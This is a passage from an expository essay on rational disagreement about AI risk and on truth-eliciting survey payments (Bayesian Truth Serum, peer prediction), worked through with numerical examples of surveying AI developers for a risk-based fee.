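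John thinks he reasons better than Mary, but he accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have thought the opposite. Their education, experience and intelligence may show which of them is more reliable, but the fact that he is John does not. People easily see this fault in others, as when they complain about a manager who rates his own judgement above that of better-qualified staff. This is why Cowen and Hanson speak of dishonesty and not just error.

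They think the habit survives because it is useful. Scientists who are too optimistic about their projects may work harder, and a salesman is more persuasive if he likes the product for its features than if he knows he likes it because it is his. The same could be true of an executive who has to raise billions of dollars for a new model, in which case his optimism would be both sincere and motivated.

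The evidence for the charge of dishonesty is weaker than the theory behind it. Cowen and Hanson start from "stylized facts" about human disagreement and admit that some may be wrong. They also estimate how many people are free of this dishonesty. If one person in ten thousand were free of it, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs of such people should have stopped disagreeing about anything that touches their self-regard. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs outside cult-like relationships, but nobody has searched for them systematically. They call the calculation crude.

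The charge also fits some disagreements about AI better than others. A developer who is sure, without test results, that its safeguards are better than its rivals' has the kind of belief Cowen and Hanson describe. A sceptic who expects the world to change slowly is not obviously flattering himself, and Cowen and Hanson allow that such general attitudes may lead to honest disagreement.

### What an honest dissenter can reject

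A person who wants to keep disagreeing could doubt that the other side is sincere. Such doubt is reasonable for public statements about AI, given the speakers' commercial and political interests. But it justifies disagreement only in proportion to its strength. Suppose Mary would adopt John's estimate if she trusted him completely, and would stay 20 percentage points away from it if she knew he was insincere. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is insincere, she should end up 2 points away. To keep most of the gap, she has to be fairly sure that he is insincere. Participants in the 2023 study would have found it hard to stay that sure about each other, because they spent weeks talking and had no fee to reduce.

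She could also accept that they share a prior but deny that this is common knowledge. Scientists with the same training, for example, might have the same prior without being certain that they do. Lederman points out that Aumann's proof needs several such conditions, including common knowledge of which prior the two people share and common knowledge that each of them updates by Bayes' rule. When he weakens any one of these conditions, he can construct cases in which two people share a prior, know each other's probabilities and still disagree, so a lasting disagreement doesn't prove that their priors differ.

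Finally, she could reject the common prior. Hanson would then ask where her prior came from. If she thinks chance could just as easily have given her John's prior and John hers, she has no good reason to favour her own. This question is awkward for the head of an AI company because, if Trout is right about the winner's curse, the most optimistic people end up in charge of the leading companies whether or not AI is dangerous. A chief executive who accepts this should trust his own optimism less.

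The dissenter has a better answer if she can give a reason that would be just as good coming from anyone else. The sceptics' argument from slow change and the concerned group's argument from extinct species both meet this standard. But neither side could show that its comparison was the right one, and Bayes' rule does not determine which one to use.

### When more evidence does not help

Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) observe in *Diverging Opinions* that people often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and go on disagreeing even when everyone knows about the disagreement. This challenges an argument economists often make for the common prior, that people have lived in the same world for so long that their beliefs should have merged by now. Different priors would matter less if enough shared evidence always overcame them.

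Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, explain how rational people can disagree even when they have the same evidence. The classic results on merging beliefs assume that everyone knows how often each observation would occur if a claim were true and how often if it were false, but real observers are less sure. For example, inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites may conclude that a country has a secret weapons programme, but if they find it in every building in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments.

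The main example has two possible states of the world and two people who initially give the first state probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. To apply this to AI testing, suppose two people watch an endless series of tests on a model that may be dangerous. The first expects a dangerous model to fail about 70% of the tests and a safe one about 30%. The second expects about 75% and 25%. Both allow a margin of one percentage point either way, and both think there is a 1% chance that the tests reveal nothing about danger.

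| Failure rate in the long run | First person's final estimate of danger | Second person's final estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Almost 100% | 67% | 33 |
| 75% | 33% | Almost 100% | 67 |
| 30% | Almost 0% | 67% | 67 |
| 25% | 33% | Almost 0% | 33 |
| Outside all these ranges | 33% | 67% | 33 |

If the model fails 70% of the tests, the first person sees exactly the failure rate he expected from a dangerous model. The second person expected 75% or 25%, so he decides the tests are uninformative and returns to his prior. They remain at least 33 points apart whatever the test results. Before the testing starts, each is about 99% sure that he will learn the truth and that the other will not. They will agree about how many future tests the model will fail but disagree about whether that makes it dangerous.

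The narrow margins make this example look artificial, and the result depends on how people treat surprising observations. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some very small uncertainty of this kind can always prevent agreement, but not that every kind will. For instance, if people's beliefs about the failure rate follow a bell curve, the lasting disagreement disappears as their uncertainty shrinks. Beliefs can also stay very close for a long time before they separate again. The paper shows that people who share evidence may still fail to agree, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

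### Four sources of disagreement

Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence, so two people who both follow the rule may still disagree because they have different priors, have different evidence, or interpret the evidence differently. They may also be estimating the chance of different events.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Can discussion remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different information | One developer has an unpublished test result | Yes, if the developer can share it and others believe it |
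| Different priors | One person expects slow change, another a sudden break | Not by itself, though people may revise a prior whose origin they come to distrust |
| Different readings of the same evidence | A failed test suggests danger to one person and a bad test to another | Sometimes, especially if they agree beforehand what a result would mean |
| Different meanings of the question | One person means extinction, another any loss of control | Yes, by fixing the event, the period and any conditions |

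Even differences in information are harder to remove when priors differ. Ann could work out Ben's coin tosses from his estimate only because she knew his prior. A government that surveys developers does not know their priors, so it would learn more from their test results than from their estimates, but a company may want to keep those results secret.

Participants in the 2023 study answered the same precise question and had time to exchange evidence, which removed many of the sources of disagreement that discussion can remove. Different priors and different readings of the evidence are the most likely explanations for most of the gap that remained. The participants searched for cruxes so that they could agree beforehand on what future events would show, but even the best questions were expected to close little of the gap.

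## How the Bayesian Truth Serum works and what different priors do to it

Much of the disagreement that survives discussion seems to come from different priors, but the guarantee behind the Bayesian Truth Serum assumes that all respondents have the same prior. When that assumption fails, a respondent with an unusual prior can expect to lose money by answering honestly and to gain by giving an answer she does not believe.

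### The score

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed the rule for multiple-choice questions, so a survey on AI risk would have to offer ranges such as "below 1%" and "above 1%". Each respondent picks an answer and predicts what share of all respondents will pick each one. Someone who picks answer *k* receives

score = log(xₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ log(yⱼ ÷ xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of respondents who picked *k*, and ȳₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for *k* (the *n*th root of the product of all *n* predictions). yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer *j*, and Σⱼ sums over all the answers. The logarithms are natural.

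The first term, the information score, is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted and negative if it is rarer. The second term, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. Across all respondents the scores add up to zero, so some people score below zero. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, suggest adding a fixed fee to every respondent's payment so that nobody loses money by taking part.

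Prelec proved that honesty earns a respondent the most on average, provided that everyone else is honest too. The proof assumes a very large number of respondents, so that no single answer changes the shares. It also assumes that respondents share a common prior about how opinions are spread among them, and that each updates it by treating her own opinion as one observation. Finally, it assumes that two people have the same posterior about the others exactly when they would give the same answer. This last assumption can fail if one engineer picks "above 1%" because of a bad test result and another picks it because she has always thought AI dangerous, since the two may have quite different expectations about their colleagues' opinions.

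Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, adds the condition that respondents care only about their score. A developer that could benefit from lower fees across the industry does not meet this condition, so the reward for honesty has to outweigh anything it could gain by lying.

### An example with a common prior

Suppose a survey question has two possible answers, "worried" and "unworried". Everyone agrees beforehand that either 70% or 30% of respondents are worried, and that the two cases are equally likely.

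A worried respondent treats her own worry as evidence for the first case and raises its probability to 70%. She therefore predicts that 58% of respondents are worried (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%). By the same reasoning, an unworried respondent gives the first case a probability of 30% and predicts that 42% are worried.

If 70% are worried, the geometric average of the predictions for "worried" is 52.6%. The answer is more common than predicted, so its information score is positive, at log(0.70 ÷ 0.526), or about 0.28. "Unworried" has an actual share of 30% and an average prediction of 46.3%, so it scores −0.43. If only 30% are worried, the two scores swap.

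| True share of worried respondents | Score for "worried" | Score for "unworried" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.28 | −0.43 |
| 30% | −0.43 | 0.28 |

Ann is an unworried respondent who thinks it 70% likely that most people are unworried. If she answers honestly, she expects to score 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43, or about 0.07 points. If she claims to be worried, she expects to score −0.22, about 0.29 points less.

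The prediction score doesn't change this comparison, because she can make the same prediction whichever answer she gives. Her best prediction is 42%, which is what she believes, and it lowers her score by 0.07 on average. Her expected total is therefore zero if she is honest and −0.29 if she lies.

### Why honesty pays when priors match

The general proof supposes that everyone except Ann is honest and looks for her best reply. Let Ben be any one of her colleagues.

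With very many honest respondents, the actual share of each answer equals the share of people who hold that opinion. Ann can't change it by lying. This step requires a large survey but no assumption about priors.

The next step compares the actual share of an answer with Ben's prediction for it. Suppose 70% of respondents are worried and Ben, who is unworried, predicted 42%. The ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.42, or 1.67. Now consider how likely the true case seemed to Ben, which was 30%, and how likely it would seem to someone who started from Ben's prior but knew of one worried and one unworried respondent. The two opinions cancel out, so that person would say 50%, and 50 ÷ 30 is also 1.67. Bayes' rule guarantees that these ratios always match. In symbols, with ω for the actual distribution of opinion,

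share of k ÷ Ben's prediction for k = P(ω | Ben's opinion and k) ÷ P(ω | Ben's opinion)

This step relies on the common prior, which ensures that each colleague's prediction follows from their opinion alone and that all these probabilities start from the same prior as Ann's.

The information score is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over all of Ann's colleagues. Her answer affects only the top half of the ratio, so by answering she chooses a set of forecasts about the true state of opinion, one for each colleague she might meet. If she says "unworried", she forecasts a 16% chance that most people are worried when the colleague is unworried and a 50% chance when the colleague is worried. If she says "worried", the chances are 50% and 84%. The logarithmic scoring rule is proper, which means she expects to score best with the forecasts that match her beliefs.

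The last step of the proof is to show that the matching forecasts belong to Ann's honest answer. The common prior matters most in this step. If Ann shares Ben's prior, is unworried and learns that Ben is unworried too, she will believe there is a 16% chance that most people are worried. If she learns that he is worried, she will believe there is a 50% chance. These are exactly the forecasts attached to "unworried". The condition about answers and posteriors then ensures that no other answer has the same forecasts, so lying costs her something.

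Ann earns the most from the prediction score by predicting the share she actually expects, whatever her prior, because the survey will reveal the true share. Different priors therefore damage only the part of the rule that pays for the answer to the main question.

Even under a common prior, honesty is only one of the possible outcomes. The same reasoning would hold if everybody swapped the labels, calling worry "unworried" and calm "worried". Cvitanić and colleagues show that, apart from such swaps, honesty is the only pattern in which each respondent would strictly lose by deviating. They regard honesty as the natural pattern for people to settle on.

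They also restate a second result of Prelec's. When everyone is honest, a respondent's total score equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual distribution of opinion, plus a term that is the same for everybody. In the example, an unworried respondent's total score is 0.25 if 30% turn out to be worried and −0.59 if 70% do. A government might be tempted to treat high scorers as better experts and give their risk estimates more weight.

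Rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted can favor the correct answer. In a survey from Prelec's 2019 lecture, 67% of respondents wrongly said that Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people had predicted that 77% would say so. The correct answer was more common than expected because those who knew it also knew that most others would get it wrong. But the score measures how well a person understands the distribution of answers. Cvitanić and colleagues warn that economists who are good at guessing how many of their colleagues will forecast high inflation aren't necessarily good at forecasting inflation. The same caution applies to a catastrophe that has never happened, where nobody knows which group is right.

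### When one respondent has a different prior

Now suppose that only Ann's prior is different. Before taking her own opinion into account, she is about 95% sure that most respondents are worried, perhaps because she has heard almost only warnings from her colleagues. Because she is calm herself, she lowers this to 90%. The other respondents still think both cases equally likely and predict as before.

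If Ann answers honestly, her expected payment is 0.9 × −0.43 + 0.1 × 0.28, or −0.36. If she claims to be worried, it is 0.21. An honest optimist would therefore maximise her expected payment by saying that she is worried.

The proof shows where the guarantee failed. Ann would still give a 79% chance that most people are worried after learning that a colleague was unworried, and 95% after learning that a colleague was worried. Neither answer's forecasts match hers, but those for "worried" (50% and 84%) are much closer than those for "unworried" (16% and 50%).

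In the opposite case, a developer is alarmed but 90% sure that most respondents are calm. An honest answer is worth −0.36 to it, and a false claim to be unworried is worth 0.21. This error is more dangerous for Trout's scheme because it removes a warning from the survey. It also serves the industry's interest in low fees. An administrator could not count on the two kinds of false answer to cancel out, because that would require roughly equal numbers of optimists who think most others are alarmed and pessimists who think most others are calm.

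Ann would gain from lying even with a prior less extreme than 95%. In this example, the unworried respondent does better by lying if her prior probability that most people are worried is above 70%, and the worried respondent does better by lying if hers is below 30%.

Larger payments would give Ann a stronger incentive to lie. If a low answer could cut a $400 million fee by 5%, the reward for honesty would have to exceed $20 million. If a respondent who shares the common prior expects to gain 0.29 points by answering honestly, each point would have to be worth about $70 million. Ann, with her different prior, would then expect to gain about $40 million by lying. Leaving her answer out of her own fee, as Trout prefers, would allow much smaller rewards, but even a small reward would give her a reason to lie.

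BTS payments go wrong when people who disagree about AI also have different priors about what their colleagues think. The optimist who starts at 0.1% and the pessimist who starts at 20% could still agree about how opinion is likely to be spread across the field. If each also took her own view as a modest clue to everyone else's, BTS could pay both for honesty, and the government would receive honest answers that disagreed.

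Being in a minority is not enough to cause this, and Prelec designed the score to have no bias towards the majority view. An optimist who knows that most of her colleagues are worried can still do well by saying she isn't, provided she thinks unworried people are more common than the others predict. Ann expects only 34% of respondents to be unworried, while the others' average prediction is 46% or 53%, depending on which case is true. She therefore expects her own opinion to be rarer than predicted, and BTS penalises such answers.

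Another respondent might see no connection between her own opinion and anyone else's. For example, a sceptic who is calm because she believes the world changes slowly could regard her calm as a fact about her own outlook. If she stays at 50–50, both answers are worth −0.07 to her, so the payment gives her no reason to prefer either one.

There is good evidence that people usually treat themselves as a clue to others. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, cite a 1977 experiment in which psychologists asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than students who were not. Dozens of studies have repeated the finding. This can be a reasonable inference from a sample of one, though psychologists first considered it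 a bias. The inference is more reasonable for students thinking about fellow students than for the head of an AI company who sees rival companies as a different group.

### When everyone already knows what everyone thinks

The formula also shows why BTS stops working when respondents already know how the others answer, a problem Trout warned about in his footnote on recent surveys. If they all know that exactly 70% of them are worried, they all predict 70%, and the ratio inside the first logarithm is 1. Its logarithm is zero, so "worried" scores nothing, and by the same calculation neither does "unworried". Everyone's prediction is also perfect, so the prediction score is zero too. Both answers therefore get the same score, and a very small outside interest is enough to decide which one a respondent gives.

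The reward for honesty shrinks well before respondents know the distribution of opinion exactly. If a published survey leaves everyone 95% sure, rather than 50% sure, that most respondents are worried, the advantage of honesty falls from 0.29 points to 0.09 for an unworried respondent and to 0.05 for a worried one. The government could multiply the payments to make up for this, but that would also multiply the gain from lying for anyone whose prior differs.

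Only a few people head the leading AI companies, and several have described their views in interviews and essays. Anyone who follows the subject can guess how Amodei and LeCun would answer if asked whether the risk exceeds 1%, so a survey confined to people like them would produce few surprises.

It is less clear what they would say in confidence. If Coxon is right that many executives express more fear in private than they do to the press, the distribution of honest answers isn't public, and the surprise that BTS depends on might return. But respondents would then have to guess how many of their rivals are hiding their fears, and because they have little shared evidence to go on, their priors could differ more.

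### A version for small groups

Even when everyone shares a prior, the original rule can reward dishonesty if there are few respondents. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three respondents in which an honest respondent expects a total score of −0.45 and a dishonest one expects 0.30. With enough respondents, honesty would give the higher expected score, but the number needed depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. This matters if a government wants to survey frontier developers separately, because there are only a handful of them.

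An alternative, the robust BTS, works with three or more respondents as long as the question has only two possible answers. Suppose Ann's colleagues are Ben and Carol. The organiser takes Ben's prediction of the share of worried respondents and moves it up if Ann says she is worried, or down if she says she isn't, by the distance from his prediction to the nearer end of the scale. If Ben predicted 42%, the new figure is 84% if Ann says she is worried and 0% if she says she isn't. The organiser treats this figure as Ann's forecast that Carol will say "worried" and scores it with the quadratic rule, a proper scoring rule under which forecasters expect to earn more the closer their forecast is to what they believe. The organiser also pays Ann separately for her own prediction, using the same rule.

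No respondent can end up with a negative payment, and the organiser can score people in groups of three, publishing each group's answers before questioning the next. This makes the rule better suited than the original to a continuous survey, although published answers would still bring later respondents' expectations closer together and weaken the reward.

The robust BTS requires respondents to share a common prior, although the organiser doesn't have to know it. The proof requires Ben's prediction to lie between two beliefs that Ann might hold about Carol once she knows Ben's opinion, one if Ann is worried and the other if she is not. With a common prior, it always does, because Ben's prediction reflects only his own opinion, and adding Ann's would move the estimate up or down from there.

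Ann breaks this condition if she began 95% sure that most people are worried. Suppose Ben is unworried and predicts 42%. Ann, who is unworried herself, would then put the chance that Carol is worried at 62%, and she would put it at 68% if she were worried. Both figures are above Ben's, so either way she wants the organiser to raise his prediction, which requires her to claim to be worried. The table compares the two rules, leaving out the payment for her prediction.

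| Payment rule and Ann's belief | Expected from honest "unworried" | Expected from false "worried" |
|---|---|---|
| BTS, common prior | 0.07 | −0.22 |
| BTS, 90% sure that most are worried | −0.36 | 0.21 |
| Robust BTS, common prior | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Robust BTS, 90% sure that most are worried | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The two rules use different scales, so only the figures within a row are comparable. Both reward the same lie in the same circumstances.

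### What the experiments tested

Weaver and Prelec doubted from the start that real respondents would satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They thought a "prior" that ignored a person's own opinion probably had little psychological reality, and they knew that people who give the same answer often make quite different predictions. They wanted to find out whether BTS would work anyway.

The experiments measured dishonesty with questionnaires on which respondents marked the names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so nobody could truthfully claim to know them. The first experiment had 133 participants and 72 items. In the BTS groups, the third of participants with the highest scores won $25 each, while in the other groups a random third did. Some participants also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which paid them to exaggerate.

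The second experiment, with 117 students and 60 items, raised this payment to 25 cents. Students in the BTS groups also earned money in proportion to their score on each item and saw the result immediately.

| Incentive | Real items recognised (1st / 2nd experiment) | Invented items "recognised" (1st / 2nd experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% / 58% | 20% / 24% |
| Payment for claiming to recognise items | 71% / 77% | 42% / 55% |
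| BTS | 57% / 54% | 14% / 13% |
| BTS and payment for claiming | 57% / 56% | 14% / 16% |

False claims more than doubled when Weaver and Prelec paid participants to exaggerate, and BTS removed almost all of that increase. This is encouraging for a scheme whose respondents have a financial reason to mislead. But Weaver and Prelec deliberately made honesty pay more than lying. In the first experiment, a participant could gain about $4.17 by claiming to recognise everything, against an expected prize of $8.33 for honesty. In the second, claiming everything would have earned about 8 cents an item, while participants actually earned 35 cents. The results do not show what happens when lying pays more than honesty.

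Weaver and Prelec also show how much the rule depends on the honesty of other respondents. They calculated scores for the group in the first experiment that had been paid only to exaggerate. So many people in that group lied that the formula would have rewarded lying. Claiming to recognise an invented item scored 0.23 on average, while denying it scored 0.08.

The payments did not prevent false answers that people apparently believed. In the second experiment, 54% of the BTS group claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented grammatical term. Weaver and Prelec think these people had confused it with "interjection". A developer that sincerely underestimates a danger would similarly give a false answer despite the payments.

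The BTS groups in both experiments had been told that the scoring rewarded honesty, so participants may have responded to that promise and not to the formula. A third experiment tested this by showing 27 people their payments without any explanation. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the second experiment's control group, which received a flat 25 cents an item, and 13% in its BTS group. They made false claims less often as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments, though the sample was small.

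Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, thinks the promise is the main explanation for most of the published results. In what he calls the "intimidation method", researchers tell people that truth pays, don't show them the formula and rely on being believed. His review finds that this makes answers more accurate. In Weaver and Prelec's fifth experiment, for example, people making real donations gave 44% of their earnings. People answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%, or 47% if they were promised a reward for honesty under BTS.

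The promise is true only if the theorem's assumptions hold and everyone else is honest, so a government that made it to developers could be misleading them. Developers could also afford to hire someone to check the formula. In a study by Barrage and Lee (2010) that Lehmann describes, 40% of participants voted for a donation when the vote counted and 81% when it was hypothetical. Telling participants about BTS lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and it worked only on women and on inexperienced participants.

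Frank and colleagues (2017) ran larger tests online. As Lehmann reports, they asked people to flip coins and roll dice in private and report the results, with extra pay for reporting heads or high numbers. One group read that an algorithm developed at MIT would measure how truthful they were, and that the top third would receive a bonus of 50 cents. A second group also saw their scores after each report, and a control group received neither the announcement nor the scores. The announcement reduced exaggeration, and showing the scores added little.

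This is weak evidence for the formula itself, because everyone knows how often a fair coin lands heads and one person's toss contains no information about anyone else's. If people report honestly and expect others to do so, each answer is about as common as predicted and scores close to zero, as it does when a survey's results are already public. The improvement in honesty must have come mainly from what people read about the algorithm.

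Neither set of experiments tested people with opposed worldviews. Weaver and Prelec studied brand names, films and scientific terms, mostly with students, and Frank and colleagues used coins and dice. Participants may have disagreed about how many others would recognise a brand of rum, but nobody recruited them for such differences or measured their priors. BTS worked despite some variation in people's predictions, which suggests that it can handle small departures from the common prior. A government can't infer from this whether it would also work when priors differ as much as those of a sceptic and an alarmed safety researcher.

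Researchers could check their own survey data for this problem. Under a common prior, people who give the same answer should make the same prediction, so an unworried respondent who predicts that 66% are worried, when the other unworried respondents predict 42%, probably had a different prior. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, and it would be hard to tell this respondent from a worried one who lied, since worried respondents predict 58%, which is not far from 66%. Lehmann found no study that reported checking whether its respondents' priors matched, although data from related surveys show that priors often differ widely.

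## Elicitation methods that allow private priors

An honest respondent can lose money under the Bayesian Truth Serum if her prior about her colleagues' opinions differs from theirs. Several later methods allow private priors by questioning people twice or by comparing answers to many similar questions. But these methods need other conditions that a survey of AI developers may not meet.

### Asking before and after

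*Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) illustrates the difficulty with reviews of a digital camera. A buyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is good. Good models satisfy 80% of buyers and bad ones 10%, so before her camera arrives she estimates a 59% chance that another buyer will be satisfied. After the camera disappoints her, she lowers that estimate to 34%.

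A second buyer thought there was only a 6% chance that the model was good. He likes his camera, so he raises his prediction from 14% to 34%. The two buyers now make the same prediction after opposite experiences, and an organiser who sees only "34%" can't tell which of them was disappointed unless he knows their priors.

The direction of the change settles it. In the basic version of Witkowski and Parkes's method, each respondent predicts a peer's signal twice, once before receiving her own signal and once after. If her prediction rises, the organiser records a high signal, and if it falls, a low one. He then pays her for both predictions:

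payment = Q(first prediction) + Q(second prediction)

Q is the quadratic scoring rule. For a prediction *p*, it equals 2*p* − *p*² if the peer's signal is high and 1 − *p*² if it is low.

Suppose two developers and an independent evaluator will each run the same dangerous-capability test on the same model. Each developer predicts whether the evaluator will report a bad result, once before running its own test and once after.

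| Developer | First prediction | Second prediction | Payment if the evaluator reports a bad result | Payment if the evaluator reports a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 5% | 15% | 0.38 | 1.98 |
| Pessimistic | 60% | 80% | 1.80 | 1.00 |

Both developers' predictions rose, so the government can infer that both saw a bad result, even though the optimistic developer's final prediction was far lower than the pessimistic developer's initial one.

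A developer maximises its expected payment by answering honestly, because each half of the payment is a proper scoring rule for one prediction and the signal the organiser infers from its answers doesn't affect that payment. The developer doesn't need to know or guess anyone else's prior. It only has to expect its peer to be honest, which is easier to believe of an evaluator with no stake in the fee than of a rival company. The method also works with as few as two respondents, which helps because there are few frontier developers.

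But the reward for honesty can be very small. Under the quadratic rule, a developer that misreports its prediction lowers its average score by the square of the difference between the reported prediction and its real one. The optimistic developer could hide its bad result by giving a second prediction just below 5% instead of 15%, which would lower its average score by about 0.01 points. Hiding the result in the same way would lower the pessimistic developer's average score by about 0.04 points.

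If hiding the result saved $20 million on the fee, each point would have to be worth $2 billion to keep the optimistic developer honest, but only $500 million for the pessimistic one. At $2 billion a point, the evaluator's report alone would change the optimistic developer's payment by $3.2 billion. The sums could be much smaller if each developer's answers did not affect its own fee. Even then, the incentive to be honest would be weakest for a confident optimist, and that is the developer whose bad news a government would most want to hear.

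Witkowski and Parkes also offer a "shadow" version, in which the developer's second report is just the result, "bad" or "good", and the organiser works out the second prediction for the developer. In the simplest form, the organiser moves the first prediction a fixed fraction of the way towards 100% if the developer answers "bad", or towards 0% if it answers "good", and scores the new figure with the quadratic rule.

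This is easier for respondents, but the organiser has to choose the right fraction. With a fraction of 20%, the optimistic developer's 5% becomes 24% if it answers "bad" and 4% if it answers "good". After seeing the bad result, its real prediction is 15%, which is slightly nearer to 24%, so it earns 0.004 points more by answering honestly. With a fraction of 40%, the two figures are 43% and 3%. Its prediction is now nearer to the lower figure, so it earns more by hiding the bad result. The pessimistic developer would be honest in both cases. To choose a fraction that is safe for everyone, the organiser has to know the smallest effect that a result could have on any respondent's prediction.

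### When the test comes before the question

Both versions require the organiser to get the first prediction before the respondent receives her signal, a condition Witkowski and Parkes call temporal separation. A travel site can do this by asking guests for a prediction when they book, but a government can't easily do it with a developer that tests its models in private.

Suppose the optimistic developer ran the test before the first question. It already puts the probability at 15%, so its best answer is 15% both times. It could reveal the bad result by answering 14.9% and then 15%, or fake a good one by answering 15% and then 14.9%. Either pair of answers would lower its expected score by a millionth of a point, so the payment no longer gives it a reason to prefer the truth.

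Witkowski and Parkes suggest that in practice an organiser could still pay respondents whose two predictions are equal, without using them as peers for anyone else. But the organiser would learn nothing about their signals. If a developer answers 15% twice, the organiser can't tell whether it has already seen a bad result or started at 15% and has seen nothing.

The evaluator could design a new test and keep it secret until every developer had made its first prediction. Developers would then predict before seeing that test's results, though they might already have learned something from similar tests of their own. A company that tests a model throughout its training may never have a clear period before it has seen relevant evidence.

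The method also requires signals with only two possible values. Suppose the test gives a danger score from 0 to 100 and both developers get 50. The optimistic one expected 20 and raises its prediction, while the pessimistic one expected 70 and lowers its own. The organiser would record a bad result for the first and a good result for the second. With graded scores, the change in a developer's prediction shows only whether the result was worse than that developer expected, so the developer's prior affects the inference again.

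### Using many similar questions

In *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, Radanovic and Faltings (2015) remove the need for a first prediction, so each respondent reports only a result. Their method assumes that all respondents form their signals in the same way. In the AI case, this would mean that any developer who tested a given model would have the same chance of a bad result, even if developers disagreed about what that chance was.

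Suppose that a developer answers "bad" about one model, which a peer has also tested. The organiser then works out the payment as follows:

1. He picks several similar models that the developer has not tested and draws one answer about each from other respondents.
2. If "bad" and "good" do not each appear at least twice among these answers, the developer earns nothing.
3. Otherwise, he chooses two models whose drawn answer was also "bad", and draws another respondent's answer about each.
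4. He pays the developer half a point, adds one point if the new answer about the first of these models matches the peer's answer, and subtracts half a point if the two new answers match each other.

The new answers show how often one "bad" result goes with another, so the developer does not have to make a prediction. Radanovic and Faltings prove that, on average, the payment equals a quadratic score for the prediction associated with the reported answer. Whatever the developer's prior, the prediction that matches its belief is the one associated with the result it actually saw.

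The method needs at least twice as many comparison models as there are possible answers, so at least four if the answers are "bad" and "good". In practice, an optimist would need many more. If it expects only 5% of tests to go badly, it sees a 1.4% chance that four comparison models will produce at least two answers of each kind, so it would expect to earn nothing almost every time, whatever it said. With 100 comparison models, the chance rises to 96%.

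No payment rule can do the same if respondents also form their signals differently. The proof compares two people, here called Ann and Ben, who have both seen a bad result. Ann believes other people's tests work like hers. Ben believes they work the opposite way, so others get good results where he gets bad ones.

Ann expects the answer "bad" to relate to everyone else's answers exactly as Ben expects "good" to, so any payment rule will offer Ben the same expected payment for "good" as it offers Ann for "bad". If the rule makes honesty strictly best for Ann, it makes lying strictly best for Ben. His belief is extreme, but a rule meant to work for all private beliefs has to work for his. Witkowski and Parkes avoid this problem because each of their respondents believes that other people's signals arise in the same way as her own.

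AI developers are closer to Ann and Ben if they design their own tests, examine their own models and decide for themselves what counts as failure. A regulator could move them closer to the easier case by having them all run a standard test on comparable models. Some differences would remain, since one team may try harder than another to bring out a dangerous ability. Radanovic and Faltings leave such intermediate cases for future work.

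Radanovic and Faltings offer a weaker guarantee for people who form signals differently. Each respondent rates several objects in turn and predicts how others will rate them. She loses a bonus if she gives two objects the same rating but makes very different predictions about them. This gives her a strict incentive to be consistent, but consistently swapping "bad" and "good" pays as well as telling the truth. Radanovic and Faltings expect people to tell the truth because it is the only consistent pattern that needs no coordination. That is less reassuring when the respondent is a developer with mostly bad results, because swapping the ratings would make it look safe.

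Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) also uses several questions, partly to stop people from agreeing without doing any work. A respondent earns one point for agreeing with a peer on a shared question, minus the rate at which the two would agree by chance, which the organiser estimates from their answers to other questions. Two evaluators who call every model safe always agree, but their estimated rate of chance agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing.

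If half of the models are dangerous and two evaluators are each right 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of the shared models, compared with 50% by chance. Honest work therefore earns 0.18 points per question on average. An evaluator who thinks that only 5% of the models are dangerous expects to earn 0.03 points, and one who thinks that 1% are dangerous expects 0.007.

Lehmann says this method requires a common prior, while Radanovic and Faltings classify it as allowing private priors. The calculation supports Radanovic and Faltings, because honest reports have a positive expected payment under each of these priors. But evaluators must still believe that their peers are right more often than wrong. Evaluators who consider everyone else's judgement worthless would expect to earn nothing, whether or not they reported honestly.

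The method also needs every question to have two possible answers and the same underlying odds. Under these conditions, Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays respondents more than the one in which everyone works hard and reports honestly. That equilibrium becomes essentially the only one if there is even a small chance that a trusted, reasonably accurate person is also answering each question. A government could therefore strengthen the incentive by having its own evaluators check models at random.

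Real test results are usually more detailed than "bad" or "good", and this can weaken the incentive to report truthfully. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, begin with a simple rule that pays people for agreeing with a peer. In their example, scores average 0 and the organiser wants everyone with a score above 0.1 to answer "high". Someone with a score of 0.11 knows that a peer's score is likely to be nearer the average, with only a 48% chance of being above 0.1, so she expects to earn more by answering "low". When people just above the cutoff do this, the cutoff in practice rises, which gives the next group the same reason to switch, until everyone answers "low".

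Dasgupta and Ghosh's method is more stable, but Frongillo and colleagues find that in many cases only one dividing line works, and the organiser can't choose it. A regulator whose rules define danger by a particular score would have trouble getting honest answers about models near that score. Frongillo and colleagues propose asking for a finer answer, such as "low", "medium" or "high", which the organiser then reduces to two categories. In their model, this gives the organiser more workable lines to choose from.

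### The price of asking only for the result

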